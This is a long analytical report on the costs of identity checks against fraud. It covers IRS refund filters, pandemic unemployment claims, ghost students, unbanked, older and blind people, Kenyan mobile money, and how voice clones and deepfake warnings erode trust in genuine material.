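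About 1.1 million taxpayers received late refunds that season, after an average of five and a half weeks. In the 2025 financial year, 3.6 million people had late refunds, and they waited an average of seven weeks for electronic returns and 14 for paper ones, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). These totals include delays from all causes, such as arithmetic errors, so the identity filters caused only some of the delays.

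The filters stopped about $1,750 of fraud for each genuine return they held in 2024, and about $490 on the 2026 season's figures. Holding the average refund of $3,275 for six weeks would cost a taxpayer about $113 if she had to borrow the money at 30% a year. On that basis the filters look worthwhile, even after counting an hour or two of her time on the phone. But the delay could cost her far more than $490 if it led to an eviction.

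The filters also protect honest taxpayers. If a thief's return gets through, the IRS takes about 20 months to resolve the victim's case. If the 13 genuine taxpayers held up for each confirmed theft each waited five and a half weeks, their combined delay would be about 16 months, slightly less than the delay the victim would have faced without the filters. A delay spread among 13 people is also easier to bear, unless they need their refunds for that month's rent.

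This comparison leaves out honest people who filed any of the 1.8 million returns in neither group. If a tenth of those returns were genuine and the filers never received an average refund of about $3,200, they would lose about $580 million. If half were genuine, they would lose $2.9 billion, more than two thirds of the $4.2 billion that the IRS says it protected. Some of these filers will prove their identity later, but their total losses could easily exceed the cost of all the temporary delays.

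The IRS could verify more returns without contacting anyone if it received pension records sooner. Employers must report wages by the end of January, but pension payers have until the end of March. In 2024 the IRS lacked the matching form for three quarters of the 20 million returns that reported pension or retirement income. TIGTA recommends an earlier deadline, which would shift some of the burden from taxpayers to pension payers. By March 2026 the IRS had also issued 6.6 million Identity Protection PINs. A taxpayer puts this number on her return, and a thief who has only her Social Security number won't know it.

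### Pandemic unemployment fraud

Before the pandemic, American states checked unemployment claims mostly for lies about work or earnings. U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity*, a guide based on state agencies' experiences, explains that their systems weren't designed to detect stolen identities. In 2020 Congress increased the payments and extended them to self-employed people, whose earnings states couldn't easily check against an employer's records. Organised criminals then applied in other people's names.

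The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates in *Unemployment Insurance* that fraudsters took $100–135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11–15% of all benefits paid. It based the estimate on a sample of payments and a statistical model. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Department of Labor replied that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" but didn't dispute that fraud had been rampant.

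Some outside experts put the loss much higher, at $400 billion, or about 44% of all benefits paid, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Estimates Double*. An analyst quoted in ProPublica's *How Unemployment Insurance Fraud Exploded During the Pandemic* considered 40–50% of the claims his group had examined highly suspect. States didn't pay every suspect claim, so applying a share like that to the money paid would greatly exaggerate the loss.

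By May 2023 states had recovered only $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments, about 1% of GAO's estimate. States therefore had a strong reason to check people before paying them. Between March 2020 and September 2021, 30 states hired outside companies to verify claimants' identities. Claimants typically scanned a document and took a selfie, or made a video call to an employee.

The Treasury estimated that most claimants finished within ten minutes. Iowa Workforce Development requires a check through the identity company ID.me with the initial claim and every weekly claim, and won't pay anyone who doesn't complete it. It reports that the check takes under five minutes on average, counting only people who passed the check. If every check took five minutes, someone who claimed for 26 weeks would spend about two and a quarter hours on them, though the weekly ones may be quicker.

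### What the checks did to payments

The best evidence on whether these checks worked comes from *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024), which covers 35 million transactions on about 84,000 debit cards that had received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits. The researchers had no list of proven fraudsters, so they used software to group cards with similar patterns and called a card suspicious if it received unusually large benefits and its holder withdrew most of the money in cash. One such card received more than $67,000 in a year, and its holder withdrew $57,000 at cash machines and banks.

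Khetan and colleagues then compared 23 states that adopted identity checks with 18 that didn't, over the six months before and after each change. The checks reduced payments to suspicious cards by 27%, and the number of those cards receiving benefits by 20%. Payments to other cards showed no statistically significant fall. The researchers estimate that the checks saved the 23 states $1.8 billion, and that all states together could have saved $9 billion by having them in place from March 2020.

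The lack of a significant fall in payments to ordinary cards doesn't rule out a loss to honest claimants. Suspicious cards received about 13% of benefits before the checks began, so a 27% cut in their payments saved about 3.6% of the total. A 4% fall in payments to everyone else would have taken as much from them as the checks saved. However, payments to ordinary cards rose slightly in later months, which makes a large loss unlikely.

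Some honest people may also have been in the suspicious group. People who receive benefits on debit cards are less likely to have a bank account, and someone without one may well withdraw her money in cash. If the check stopped her payments, that would count as a success in the study. Fraudsters may also have moved from states with checks to states without them, which would widen the gap between the two groups of states and overstate the checks' benefit to the country as a whole.

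Khetan and colleagues measured payments rather than delays, so a claimant who received all her money six weeks late might not affect their results. Notes on the Crises' *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud* describes a part-time delivery driver in Maryland whose claim the state initially approved. She could see her weekly payments online but couldn't spend them, because ID.me hadn't been able to verify her and the state was holding back her debit card. Her case shows that a person can appear to be receiving benefits she can't spend, but not how often this happened.

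Formal refusals are also a poor measure of the harm, because a claimant can be stuck without receiving a decision. Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) reports that some states received hundreds of obvious bot applications a day, and that officials asked whether they had to send the bots decisions that could be appealed. If a state stops sending these decisions to suspected bots, a genuine claimant mistaken for a bot can't appeal and won't be counted among its refusals. The Labor Department's inspector general also urged "extreme caution" about facial recognition because it might discriminate against some claimants.

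### The dispute over Arizona's savings

ID.me makes much larger claims for its product. Taylor (2024), testifying to Congress on the company's behalf, said it had contracts with dozens of state workforce agencies. According to ID.me's *Arizona Department of Economic Security saves over $40 billion*, its identity check cut new weekly claims for pandemic benefits in Arizona from 570,409 to 6,700 in five weeks during autumn 2020, a fall of 98.8%.

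Most of those claims must have been fraudulent, since 570,000 people is about 8% of the state's population, too many to have newly lost their jobs in one week. The check, or the news that it was coming, probably deterred many criminals. But $40 billion is about 22 times what Khetan and colleagues estimate for 23 states combined. The $40 billion figure makes sense only if Arizona would otherwise have kept paying an enormous number of fraudulent claims. Khetan and colleagues instead estimated how much less money reached suspicious cards.

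The fall in continued claims, from 268,556 to 85,174 in a single week, is harder to interpret. If only 5% of the missing claimants were genuine, more than 9,000 people went without a payment they were probably relying on. In its headline, ID.me treats the fall in new claims as a fall in fraud, and so counts honest applicants who gave up among the impostors it stopped. The Social Security Administration made a similar assumption about people who didn't resubmit a request to change their bank details.

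None of these sources reports how many honest claimants the checks held up. Suppose 13% of 1,000 claimants are impostors, which is near the middle of GAO's range. The check stops 27% of them, or 35 people, and misses the other 95. If it also turns away 10.5% of the 870 genuine claimants at the first attempt, as the best selfie product did in the government's controlled tests, it holds up 91 of them, or about 2.6 honest people for every impostor stopped.

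### Ghost students

A ghost student is an impostor who enrols at a college under a stolen or invented identity to collect financial aid. Community colleges are an easy target because they admit almost anyone, charge low fees and teach many courses online. If a grant is larger than the fees, the college pays the student the difference for living costs, and the impostor keeps it.

Someone who enrols fake students to steal financial aid has to make them look real until the money arrives. AI can write introductions, forum posts and early assignments for dozens of them at once, so it reduces the work of this fraud in a way that it doesn't for tax refund theft. If colleges check identity at enrolment, they don't have to judge whether coursework is genuine, which is difficult when real students use AI too.

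In June 2025 the US Department of Education told colleges to check the identity of about 125,000 first-time aid applicants for that summer's term. The applicants had to show government photo identification in person or on a live video call. Colleges would have checked nine genuine students for every fake one if 10% of the applicants were fake, and 99 if 1% were.

The identity check might take a few minutes for a student with a driving licence and a webcam, but a student who has to replace a lost licence could miss the start of term. If her aid arrives late, she may not be able to buy books or pay rent. Some students will postpone college or never go. But removing ghost students also directly benefits genuine ones by freeing places in popular classes.

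A college can't assume that everyone who fails to show identification is a ghost student. Suppose 1,000 applicants don't respond to the identity check, and staff phone a random 100 of them. If 20 turn out to be genuine students who had trouble with the check, then about 200 of the 1,000 are probably genuine. The college would then know roughly how many genuine students it was losing and could help some of them enrol.

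### Why the ratios differ so much

The table compares these programmes with the two Social Security checks. No actual count is available for unemployment benefits or student aid, so the table uses the illustration above for unemployment and omits student aid. The IRS ranges depend on how many of the returns in neither group were genuine.

| Check | Honest people held per impostor stopped | Fraud stopped per honest person held |
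|---|---|---|
| Unemployment selfie check (illustration) | 2.6 | Unknown |
| IRS filters, 2024 | 13 (range 1.2–23) | $1,750 |
| IRS filters, 2026 season | 20 (range 0.8–43) | $490 |
| Social Security code for bank changes | About 150 | $16 |
| Social Security three-day hold on phone claims | 55,000 | $0.44 |

The Social Security rows use the previous section's assumptions, including that the code stops all the fraud and that both suspicious claims were fraudulent. The effect of being held also differs between rows. Someone claiming a pension by phone waited three days, someone changing her bank details possibly had to visit an office, and a taxpayer often waited several weeks. The last column accounts for these differences better than the ratio does, because it shows the most the check can cost each honest person, on average, before it does more harm than good.

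Identity checks on unemployment claims have a low ratio because impostors were so common. Impostors were rarer in tax, where confirmed identity thefts made up only 0.11% of the returns filed in 2024, compared with the 0.53% of Social Security bank changes that were fraudulent. Even if every return confirmed as neither theft nor genuine was a theft, the share would be only about 1.2%.

The IRS gets a better ratio because it chooses whom to check. Its filters flag fewer than 3% of taxpayers, and at least 4% of the returns they flag are fraudulent. Each theft also involves thousands of dollars more than the typical diverted Social Security payment. If the IRS instead required a selfie check from everyone, a product that refused 10.5% of genuine people would turn away about 17 million taxpayers at the first attempt, or 93 for each theft the IRS confirmed in 2024.

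These ratios all omit undetected impostors. More than 500,000 identity theft victims have open cases with the IRS, and a case takes about 20 months. If the backlog is roughly stable, about 300,000 new cases must open each year, well above the 185,000 thefts that the filters confirmed in 2024. Not every case involves a refund paid to a thief, but the filters may well miss more thefts than they confirm.

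The records also leave out honest people who never apply, perhaps because they have heard that the identity check for unemployment benefits takes hours or know that their only identification has expired. Phoning applicants who dropped out won't reach these people, because the agency doesn't have their names.

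## Surveys and interviews: older, disabled and unbanked people

A survey of ordinary households will include some people who never applied, whom an agency can't phone. In June 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, surveyed almost 30,000 households. FDIC (2024) found that 4.2% of households, or about 5.6 million nationally, were unbanked, meaning that nobody in the household had a checking or savings account. Unbanked households could give several reasons for having no account and then pick the main one.

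| Reason for having no account | Gave this reason | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough money for the minimum balance | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Distrust of banks | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| More privacy without a bank | 33.9% | 5.1% |
| Fees too high | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Fees too unpredictable | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| No identification of the kind a bank requires | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| Past problems with banking or credit | 12.3% | 3.4% |

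Missing identification is therefore a small part of the explanation. About 730,000 households mentioned it, and 290,000, or 0.2% of all American households, called it the main reason. More than six times as many, 33.4% of unbanked households, gave fees or minimum balances as the main reason. On this evidence, identity checks are not what keeps most unbanked Americans out of banks.

Among unbanked households that had never had an account, 20.4% said they lacked the right identification, compared with 4.8% of those that used to have one. About 29% of unbanked households were at least somewhat interested in having an account, and 16.4% of those lacked the identification to open one. That is roughly 270,000 households, some of which also couldn't meet the minimum balance.

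The list of reasons had no option for someone whose licence was valid but whose scan failed. That person might have chosen "other", which was the main reason for 18.1% of households, or said that they didn't trust banks. Some people who mentioned privacy may have meant that they didn't want to hand over their documents. But even if every household whose main reason was privacy meant that, the share whose main reason was identity would only double to 10.2%.

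### Whether more people are losing their accounts

The FDIC survey predates many of the checks that banks have added against deepfakes, and the FDIC has since revised its questions for a 2025 round. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveyed nearly 13,000 adults in October 2025, and its *Banking* (2026) reports that 6% of adults were unbanked. The FDIC's figure is lower, at 4.2%, at least partly because it counts households rather than adults. A 25-year-old with no account who lives with his parents is unbanked in the Federal Reserve's figures, but the FDIC counts his household as banked if his mother has an account.

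The Federal Reserve's estimate of the share of American adults without a bank account has stayed at 6% since 2021, so there is no sign that cheap voice cloning and deepfakes pushed large numbers of people out of banking. Rounding could easily hide a smaller effect, because 6% could mean anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, a range of more than two million people. The survey was also online, so it probably missed some of the people who have the most trouble with online checks.

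The FDIC's survey found that about 0.5% of households, or 670,000, had no bank account but had had one in the previous 12 months. Of these, 64% were interested in having an account again, compared with 26% of unbanked households that had lost or given up an account longer ago. Some of the recently unbanked households may be honest customers whose accounts the bank closed on suspicion. Others will have run out of money or closed the account over fees, and the published figures don't separate these groups.

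### People without accounts in poorer countries

The World Bank's Global Findex is the main international survey of this kind. According to Microfinance Gateway's *Global Findex Database*, it covered about 145,000 adults in 141 economies in 2024 and found that 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile money service. Lack of money is the main barrier for most of them, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025). *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary by the Luxembourg financial technology centre LHoFT, also lists high fees, distance and missing documents. In Nigeria, 22% of adults without accounts blamed the cost of financial services, Economic Confidential reports.

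The Findex figures also give a rough upper limit on how many people lack an account because they have no identity document. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults now have one, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*, and 75% have an account. If the 5% without identification all lacked accounts, they would make up a fifth of the 25% without an account. The real share is probably lower, since some people without identification opened accounts before the rules tightened or use services that don't require it.

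That ceiling doesn't hold in eight African countries, including Uganda, Tanzania and Mozambique, where fewer than 70% of people have identity documents. The ceiling also leaves out people who have an identity card but not the proof of address that a bank asks for.

A remote check that asks for a selfie and a photo of an identity document requires a smartphone. The World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) reports that about 900 million of the 1.3 billion adults without accounts have a mobile phone, but only 530 million have a smartphone. The other 770 million, or 59%, couldn't complete such a check on their own phone, even with good documents. *Global Progress in Identification*, from the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), reports that 2.9 billion people have no digital identity they can use for online transactions. If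 banks in developing economies adopt selfie checks against deepfakes before cheap smartphones reach everyone, lack of a smartphone could become a bigger obstacle than lack of documents.

### Older customers

Older Americans are less likely than average to be unbanked. The FDIC put the unbanked rate at 2.9% for households headed by someone aged 65 or over, and the Federal Reserve put it at 2% for adults aged 60 and over. Identity checks are therefore more likely to cause them trouble when they use an existing account than when they open their first one.

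Only 19.3% of banked households in the FDIC's oldest group mainly used a phone to access their account, compared with 76.6% of those headed by someone under 25. The older group's share has risen fast, from 2.5% in 2017, but most older customers would still have to change how they bank if they could only pass a check through an app. These figures don't show how many of them own a smartphone but don't bank on it, or how many hold a current photo ID. Someone who has stopped driving may have let their licence expire, and would then need new ID too. Older customers may also do worse at the check itself, as older people did with active liveness checks in the US government's laboratory tests.

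Older people also have more to gain from protection. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 26% of adults aged 60 and over had experienced financial fraud in the past year, twice the share among those under 30. Credit card fraud accounts for most of the gap, and customers don't usually have to pay for it. Other fraud was almost as common among adults under 30 (7%) as among those 60 and over (9%), but the older group lost more each time.

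| Money lost to fraud other than on credit cards, before any recovery | Aged 18–44 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Half of victims lost at least | $400 | $800 |
| A quarter lost at least | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| A tenth lost at least | $3,000 | $15,000 |

These figures cover every kind of fraud, so they are only a guide to impersonation, but they allow a rough estimate of what protection is worth. Even if every loss was at the bottom of its band, the average older victim lost about $2,280. About 9% of older adults experienced this kind of fraud, and 65% of those affected across all ages lost money. The expected loss is therefore at least $130 a year for each older adult.

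If a new check prevented a tenth of that, it would save 100 older customers $1,300 a year. If each of them spent ten minutes on it, they would lose about $390 worth of time at the $23.47 an hour that Social Security uses. The remaining $910 would be wiped out if one of the 100 were locked out of her account and that cost her $910. So the check could benefit older customers on average and still leave the one who can't pass it much worse off.

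Whether a check prevents even a tenth of the losses depends on the type of fraud. A selfie check may stop a thief from logging in as an older customer, but not a scam in which she sends the money herself. A payment hold might help with that kind of scam, and it doesn't require a smartphone. She could reasonably want her bank to delay more of her transfers and ask for fewer selfies.

### Blind users and visual checks

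The FDIC found that 11.2% of working-age households headed by someone with a disability had no bank account, three times the rate for other working-age households. That figure reflects low incomes as well as inaccessible services, and it doesn't measure how identity checks affect disabled people.

Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, asked blind and low-vision Americans about exactly that. They interviewed 16 people over Zoom about proving their identity to government services, mostly Social Security, and analysed 219 posts from Reddit forums. (Their methods section and their table of results give the number of interviews as 13.)

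Photographing an identity card was a common point of failure, because the user has to line up the card inside a frame when she can see neither. One participant had tried repeatedly to upload her card and could no longer read her benefit letters online. Another held the phone at elbow height to steady it, then ran the picture through text recognition software to check whether he had photographed the right side. That worked, but it added a step that sighted users don't need.

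Selfies caused trouble for a similar reason, though the problem was the design rather than face recognition. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guides the user with sounds and vibrations. He found ID.me much less accessible because its instructions for positioning his face were visual rather than spoken. A company could fix this without accepting any more impostors.

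Even one-time codes caused problems. One woman had to leave the login page to fetch a code from her email, and when she came back the page had reset and sent her a new one. Another participant logged in every month without knowing whether the login had worked, because the page gave no confirmation her screen reader could read aloud.

Going to an office didn't necessarily help. Participants described check-in terminals at Social Security offices that had no braille or raised buttons, and an option for blind visitors that didn't change the process. One blind visitor needed a friend to read out the screen and had to say her Social Security number aloud in a waiting room. The agency asks for the number to keep impostors out, but people nearby could have overheard it.

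Oommen and Sharma regard this as a general pattern. Few people can abandon a check they must pass to get their income, so they find a less safe way through it. Some participants let a volunteer or a member of staff fill in their forms. Others used an app that connects blind people with sighted strangers by live video. One made up answers to her security questions because the true ones could be found in obituaries, which is sensible, but she may forget them. Each workaround gives somebody else a chance to impersonate the user, and counts of false rejections don't include fraud that begins with a dishonest helper.

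One participant had a good experience with a private company that let him show his documents to a trained agent on a video call. The agent told him how to hold them, so he could complete the check himself. NIST's trusted referees could offer the same help.

### The phone and cloned voices

Several participants worried about voice cloning because the phone was their most accessible way to reach Social Security. One had heard cloned voices and couldn't tell them from real ones. Another said that a neighbour had lost $15,000 to a fake call about a family emergency, and that her own family had since agreed on code words.

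If a bank replaces voice recognition with a selfie check because of voice cloning, a sighted customer spends a little more time, but a blind customer may lose the only check she could pass without help. One participant had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers after an attempted fraud. Ignoring such calls is good advice, but she could miss a genuine call-back from Social Security about her bank details.

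The study is weaker evidence of how widespread the fear is. Ten of the 13 people in the results table raised concerns about AI, compared with three of the 219 Reddit posts. But the interviewers had asked participants directly what they thought of AI that can mimic voices and faces, and most people would express some concern if asked that. Similarly, Oommen and Sharma searched Reddit for phrases such as "social security fraud", so it isn't surprising that fraud was the most common subject of the posts.

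Two of the 16 participants reported no challenges, and a third said Social Security's system worked well once they had registered. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and interviewed people by video call, so they probably missed blind people who are less comfortable with technology, which would understate the problem. People with bad experiences may also have been more willing to take part, which would overstate it. Sixteen interviews can't show which bias is larger, so although they are good evidence of how a check can fail a blind person, they are very poor evidence of how often this happens.

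### Identity cards and fingerprints in Kenya

Some of the blind participants preferred fingerprints, which they could give by touch. Mobile money customers in Kenya also liked the idea of using fingerprints. Mobile money lets people keep and send money by phone without a bank account, and they deposit or withdraw cash through local agents, who are often shopkeepers. Kenyan customers must show an identity card each time they use an agent, who copies their name and number into a book.

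Sowon, Munyendo and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services*, tested an alternative with 32 customers and 15 agents in March 2024. To withdraw cash, the customer would use her own phone to prove her identity to the mobile money company, by fingerprint or face scan on a smartphone or by voice on a basic phone, and then enter the amount and her PIN. The company would send the same one-time code to her and the agent, who would hand over the cash if the codes matched. The agent would never see her card, name or number.

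Participants had many complaints about the cards, and almost all preferred biometrics. Customers forgot their cards, and agents then had to turn away business. One customer discovered that someone had used her ID number to register another SIM card. One agent said fraudsters now carried fake cards, so the check wasn't very secure.

However, they were comparing a familiar nuisance with a simulation in which no fingerprint scan could fail. The customers used paper screens and invented identities while a researcher played the part of the phone. Real fingerprint checks in Jharkhand left some people without their rations. One of the Kenyan agents pointed out that a construction worker's fingerprints may be too worn to read, and others expected older people and those who can't read to struggle. Sowon and colleagues had excluded one volunteer for failing a reading test, so they couldn't find out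 how customers who can't read would manage.

The voice option is especially worrying because basic phones have more than 40% of the Kenyan market, and their owners would have to rely on voice, which is now the easiest biometric to copy. Participants mostly worried about using it when they had a cold or having to speak up in a shop. If the company later withdrew voice checks because of cloning, customers with basic phones would have to go back to carrying a card, while smartphone owners could keep using their fingerprints.

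The proposal handles helpers better. Kenyans often send a friend or relative to collect cash, and most interviewees did this by handing over their phone and PIN or other personal details. One woman changed her PIN each time the helper came back. Under the new system, the customer would name the person collecting the money, who would confirm the withdrawal on their own phone with their own PIN. A bank could do something similar for a blind customer by giving her helper a separate login with limited powers. It would then know who was acting for her, whereas it can't tell a daughter using her mother's password from a thief. But the Kenyan version requires the helper to have a registered phone, and one customer pointed out that this would prevent her from sending her teenager.

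### One person, several barriers

These groups can't be added together to estimate how many people identity checks exclude, because the same person can belong to more than one. In the FDIC's figures, unbanked households that gave any reason for not having an account gave three on average, and the shares that gave the three reasons to do with fees and minimum balances add up to 102.3%. Someone who can't afford to replace her identity card may cite both money and identification. In the Findex survey, the expense of getting a document was one of the most common reasons for not having one.

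People also remember less clearly over time why they have no account. Nearly nine in ten unbanked households had been without one for at least a year. Someone whom a bank turned away ten years ago over a missing document, for example, may now say only that they don't trust banks.

Adding up separate surveys makes the problem worse, because nobody can tell which people appear in more than one. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have no valid photo ID, 120 have no smartphone and 80 can't see well enough to use a camera unaided. These add up to 300. But suppose also that 50 people lack both the ID and the phone, 30 lack a phone and can't see well, and 20 lack ID and can't see well, with ten people in all three groups. The number who face at least one barrier is then

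100 + 120 + 80 − 50 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 210

Three separate surveys would overstate the number by 43% and make the problem look easier to solve than it is. If the town gave a free identity card to everyone without one, only 40 of those 100 people could then pass the check. The other 60 would still need a phone, help with the camera or both.

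## Experiments and surveys on lost trust

Lost trust is the harm that follows when people ignore or doubt something genuine because fakes are common. Even someone who can pass every identity check may not be believed. For example, a customer may hang up on her bank's fraud team because the caller's voice could be cloned, and then lose the money the team was calling to protect. Such doubt can hurt both parties, and the harm resembles the loss of honest trade that Akerlof thought dishonest sellers cause.

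Some of this doubt is worth having. To use invented numbers, suppose a bank's customers receive 1,000 messages in its name, 100 of them fake, and the bank then warns them about fakes.

| | Fakes rejected, out of 100 | Genuine messages rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50 | 90 |
| After the warning | 70 | 198 |
| After the warning, if nobody could tell real from fake | 70 | 630 |

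Customers in the top two rows are equally good at telling real messages from fake ones. The warning only makes them more likely to reject any message, so they reject 20 more fakes and 108 more genuine messages. If believing a fake costs $1,000 and ignoring a genuine message costs $150, the extra caution saves $20,000 and loses $16,200, so it is justified.

In the bottom row, customers can no longer tell genuine messages from fakes and reject messages at random. Stopping 20 more fakes would then always mean rejecting another 180 genuine messages, at a cost of $27,000, so extra caution would do more harm than good. Psychologists measure this ability with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero when people can't tell real from fake and about 1.3 in the top two rows.

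### Genuine voices that sound fake

People have trouble telling human voices from AI ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners in Britain. One group heard them mixed with 40 AI voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular. The other heard them mixed with clones of the 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech.

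| | Mixed with generic AI voices | Mixed with clones |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings judged human | 81% | 62% |
| AI voices judged human | 41% | 58% |
| d′ | 1.30 | 0.10 |

The share of human voices that listeners judged to be human fell by 19 percentage points, although the recordings hadn't changed. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made listeners second-guess themselves, while obviously artificial voices made the human ones sound more real by comparison. When another 50 listeners heard all three kinds together, they judged 72% of the human voices and 70% of the clones to be human.

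The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would doubt a genuine caller. Each recording was a single sentence, and the researchers removed the breaths and hesitations that help a voice sound human. The listeners also knew that some of the voices were artificial, whereas most people don't think about that possibility when they answer the phone.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners in a larger test were slightly better at detecting clones. They used a commercial service to clone 220 American speakers and asked 300 listeners to judge clips one at a time. Listeners recognised 67.4% of the real voices as real and 60.8% of the clones as AI. Another 304 listeners, who didn't know that any voices were artificial, heard clips in pairs. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80%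 of the time.

If people judged their phone calls as those 300 listeners judged the clips, and one caller in 100 was a clone, they would suspect roughly 53 genuine callers for each clone they caught. They should do better on real calls. Half of the clips were fake, so listeners had more reason for suspicion than they would in everyday calls. Barrington and colleagues also found that people did better when clips were longer and speech was unscripted, as in a conversation. But a worried customer on a bad line may do worse.

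In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 participants heard the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by generic AI voices. They classified 37.5% correctly. Most participants mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

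The participants' score of 37.5% is worse than guessing. This probably reflects the particular recordings more than people's general ability to tell the voices apart, since the experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices. The result is better evidence that the usual cues mislead people than of how often people are wrong.

According to Barrington and colleagues, earlier researchers found detection accuracy of 70–80% with less advanced cloning tools. The tests differed too much to show a trend, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that people can't reliably detect AI voices unaided. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, cites a pooled accuracy estimate of 55.5% for deepfakes of all kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

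Ashraf argues that people should stop trying to spot fakes and instead confirm any unusual request through a separate channel. For example, a customer could hang up and ring the number on her card. That protects her however good the voice clone is, but she has to do it for genuine calls too, so the loss of trust takes up her time. Ashraf also expects criminals to adapt by intercepting the calls people make to check.

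### What warnings do to belief in real recordings

Most research on deepfakes and belief in genuine material uses political videos. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment with a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. It deceived only about one viewer in six. However, about 36% of those who saw a shortened version were unsure whether Obama had really said it, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

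Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether a warning alone could make people doubt a real video. They placed a message above some clips saying that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said. In one experiment, 700 people watched a deepfake of an actor playing a politician. The warning raised the share who called it fake from 24.2% to 35.4%. In another, 1,925 people watched a real clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who called that clip fake from 24.2% to 34.6%.

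The warning therefore made people more suspicious without making them any better at detecting fakes. People who saw it were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, although they had just watched him do so. Ternovski and colleagues point out that people outside an experiment rarely see a warning directly above a video, so its effect may have weakened by the time they watch one.

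A warning may also have effects that people don't report. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes three experiments with deepfake videos in which someone appears to confess to wrongdoing. A general warning didn't make viewers more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it did make them think the person less guilty. This doubt was useful because the videos were fake. If viewers discount a genuine confession in the same way, asking them whether it is a deepfake won't reveal the harm.

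Teaching people what to look for seems to work better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared several kinds of training for recognising AI-generated images, using 1,112 Americans. A set of tips illustrated with examples, such as hands with missing or merged fingers, worked best. It raised the share of fakes that people caught from 61.3% to 74.3%, but lowered the share of real images they recognised as real from 84.0% to 80.0%.

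Geissler and colleagues conclude that the tips didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive and couldn't rule out a fall of up to nine points. When they repeated the experiment with 561 people, the tips worked about as well on fakes as before and made almost no difference to real images. In that repeat, a game that taught the same cues did make people reject more real images.

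The table applies these results to 100 fakes and 900 genuine items, the same mix as in the bank example.

| | More fakes rejected | More genuine items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General warning (Ternovski and colleagues) | 11 | 94 |
| Illustrated tips, main experiment (Geissler and colleagues) | 13 | 36 |
| Illustrated tips, repeat | 13 | 2 |
| Game, repeat | 9 | 77 |

If each fake believed costs $1,000 and each genuine item ignored costs $150, the general warning would save about $11,000 and lose about $14,000. The illustrated tips would save much more than they lost in both experiments. The comparison is rough because the warning was about videos and the tips were about still images. The benefit of the tips had largely faded after two weeks in the main experiment, though it lasted better in the repeat. Tips about fingers will stop helping once image generators draw hands correctly.

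A bank could apply this by telling customers, "We will never ask you to move money to a safe account." Customers can check a call against that rule even if they can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, whereas "Beware of cloned voices" gives them a reason to distrust every call.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about genuine recordings helps anyone who appears in an embarrassing one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". For example, a politician benefits when he dismisses a true story as fake and people believe him.

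In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise five experiments they ran with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician said something offensive. Some then saw a response from him calling the story false or a deepfake, while others saw no response or, in some experiments, an apology or a simple denial.

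In one experiment, a politician's false claim that a real scandal was misinformation reduced opposition to him among people who had only read about the scandal. Of those who saw no response from him, 44% opposed him, compared with 32–34% of those who saw the false claim. Even supporters of the other party were affected. The claim mostly did not help him when people had watched the scandal on video. They seem to have trusted what they had seen, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on a genuine recording.

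The video result may not last. Schiff and colleagues say their latest experiment hints that false claims of deepfakes become more effective as more people learn about the technology. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a dividend for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

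Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology. They were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. But an apology confirms the accusation, so part of the gap may reflect the harm done by apologising rather than any benefit from lying. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the gap came from people believing the video was fake. Schiff and colleagues had compared lying about a video with saying nothing, which is a stricter test of whether lying helps.

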